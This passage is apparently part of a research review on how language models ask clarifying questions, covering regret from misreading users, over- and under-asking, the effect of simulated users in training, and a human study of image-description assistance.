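Mistakes about what the user meant account for the largest part of the regret for three of the four models. Length accounts for the next largest part, but a model could not avoid all of that loss. Adding each model's reward to its regret gives the planner's score, which is above 0.99, so the planner lost almost no reward by asking questions. A language model has to write its questions and answers in words, so it would have some regret even if it made every decision perfectly.

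A model could arrive at the wrong meaning because it didn't ask, asked the wrong thing, misused the reply or stopped too soon, and the averages don't separate these causes. In other experiments, Khebour and Krishnaswamy found failures in deciding whether to ask and in stopping. Using the answers seems to be less of a problem, since the models Dai and colleagues tested did much better when they read conversations in which people had asked the questions.

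Some models ask too many questions. K2-Think V2 identified the right meaning 74 percent of the time, but it averaged about four questions and wrote so much that its reward was −4.2. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and was right only 39 percent of the time.

The models did worse on shopping requests. The best of the three tested did about as well as answering immediately, and the worst lost twice as much as the planner gained by asking.

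### Simulated users and real ones

The choice of simulated user can change what a model learns. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulated user during training, CIGAsk's score barely fell, from 0.795 to 0.783. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell to 0.677, and the assistant asked about only 46 percent of ambiguous queries. The smaller simulator gave a reply consistent with the user's meaning in only one of the eight conversations they checked. For example, it might say "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user meant a change between two quarters. When the simulator replies this way, a good question earns little reward, so training discourages the assistant from asking it.

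Even accurate simulators tend to be more cooperative than people. In RegretBench, replacing the cooperative user with one who gave contradictory replies cut Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward from 0.57 to 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick identified the right meaning about as often, but asked an average of 2.5 questions instead of 1.6.

Of the five training approaches compared above, only the one for image requests has been tested with real people. In a preregistered study, Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people reproduce photographs by describing them to the assistant. Each person completed three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one. They could answer up to 15 questions per round and decided when to stop.

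| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, although both the questions and their answers were longer. The improvement was significant but smaller than in simulation. The model's largest advantage over the untrained version with real people was 0.034, less than its smallest advantage with simulated users, 0.040, on the same kinds of similarity measure. This may be partly because people had already written detailed requests, with a median length of 74 words, and nobody had deliberately removed anything from them.

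The photograph also stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could check it to answer any question. Someone with only a vague idea of the picture they want has no image to check, and their answers might change during the conversation. Participants also decided when to end the questioning, so the study did not test whether the model would stop asking questions at the right time.

People also stopped answering for reasons the simulation left out. The simulated user's patience did not depend on how well the conversation was going, but real users answered fewer questions when the questions were better. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough. They propose simulating users whose patience depends on how much important information they still have to give.
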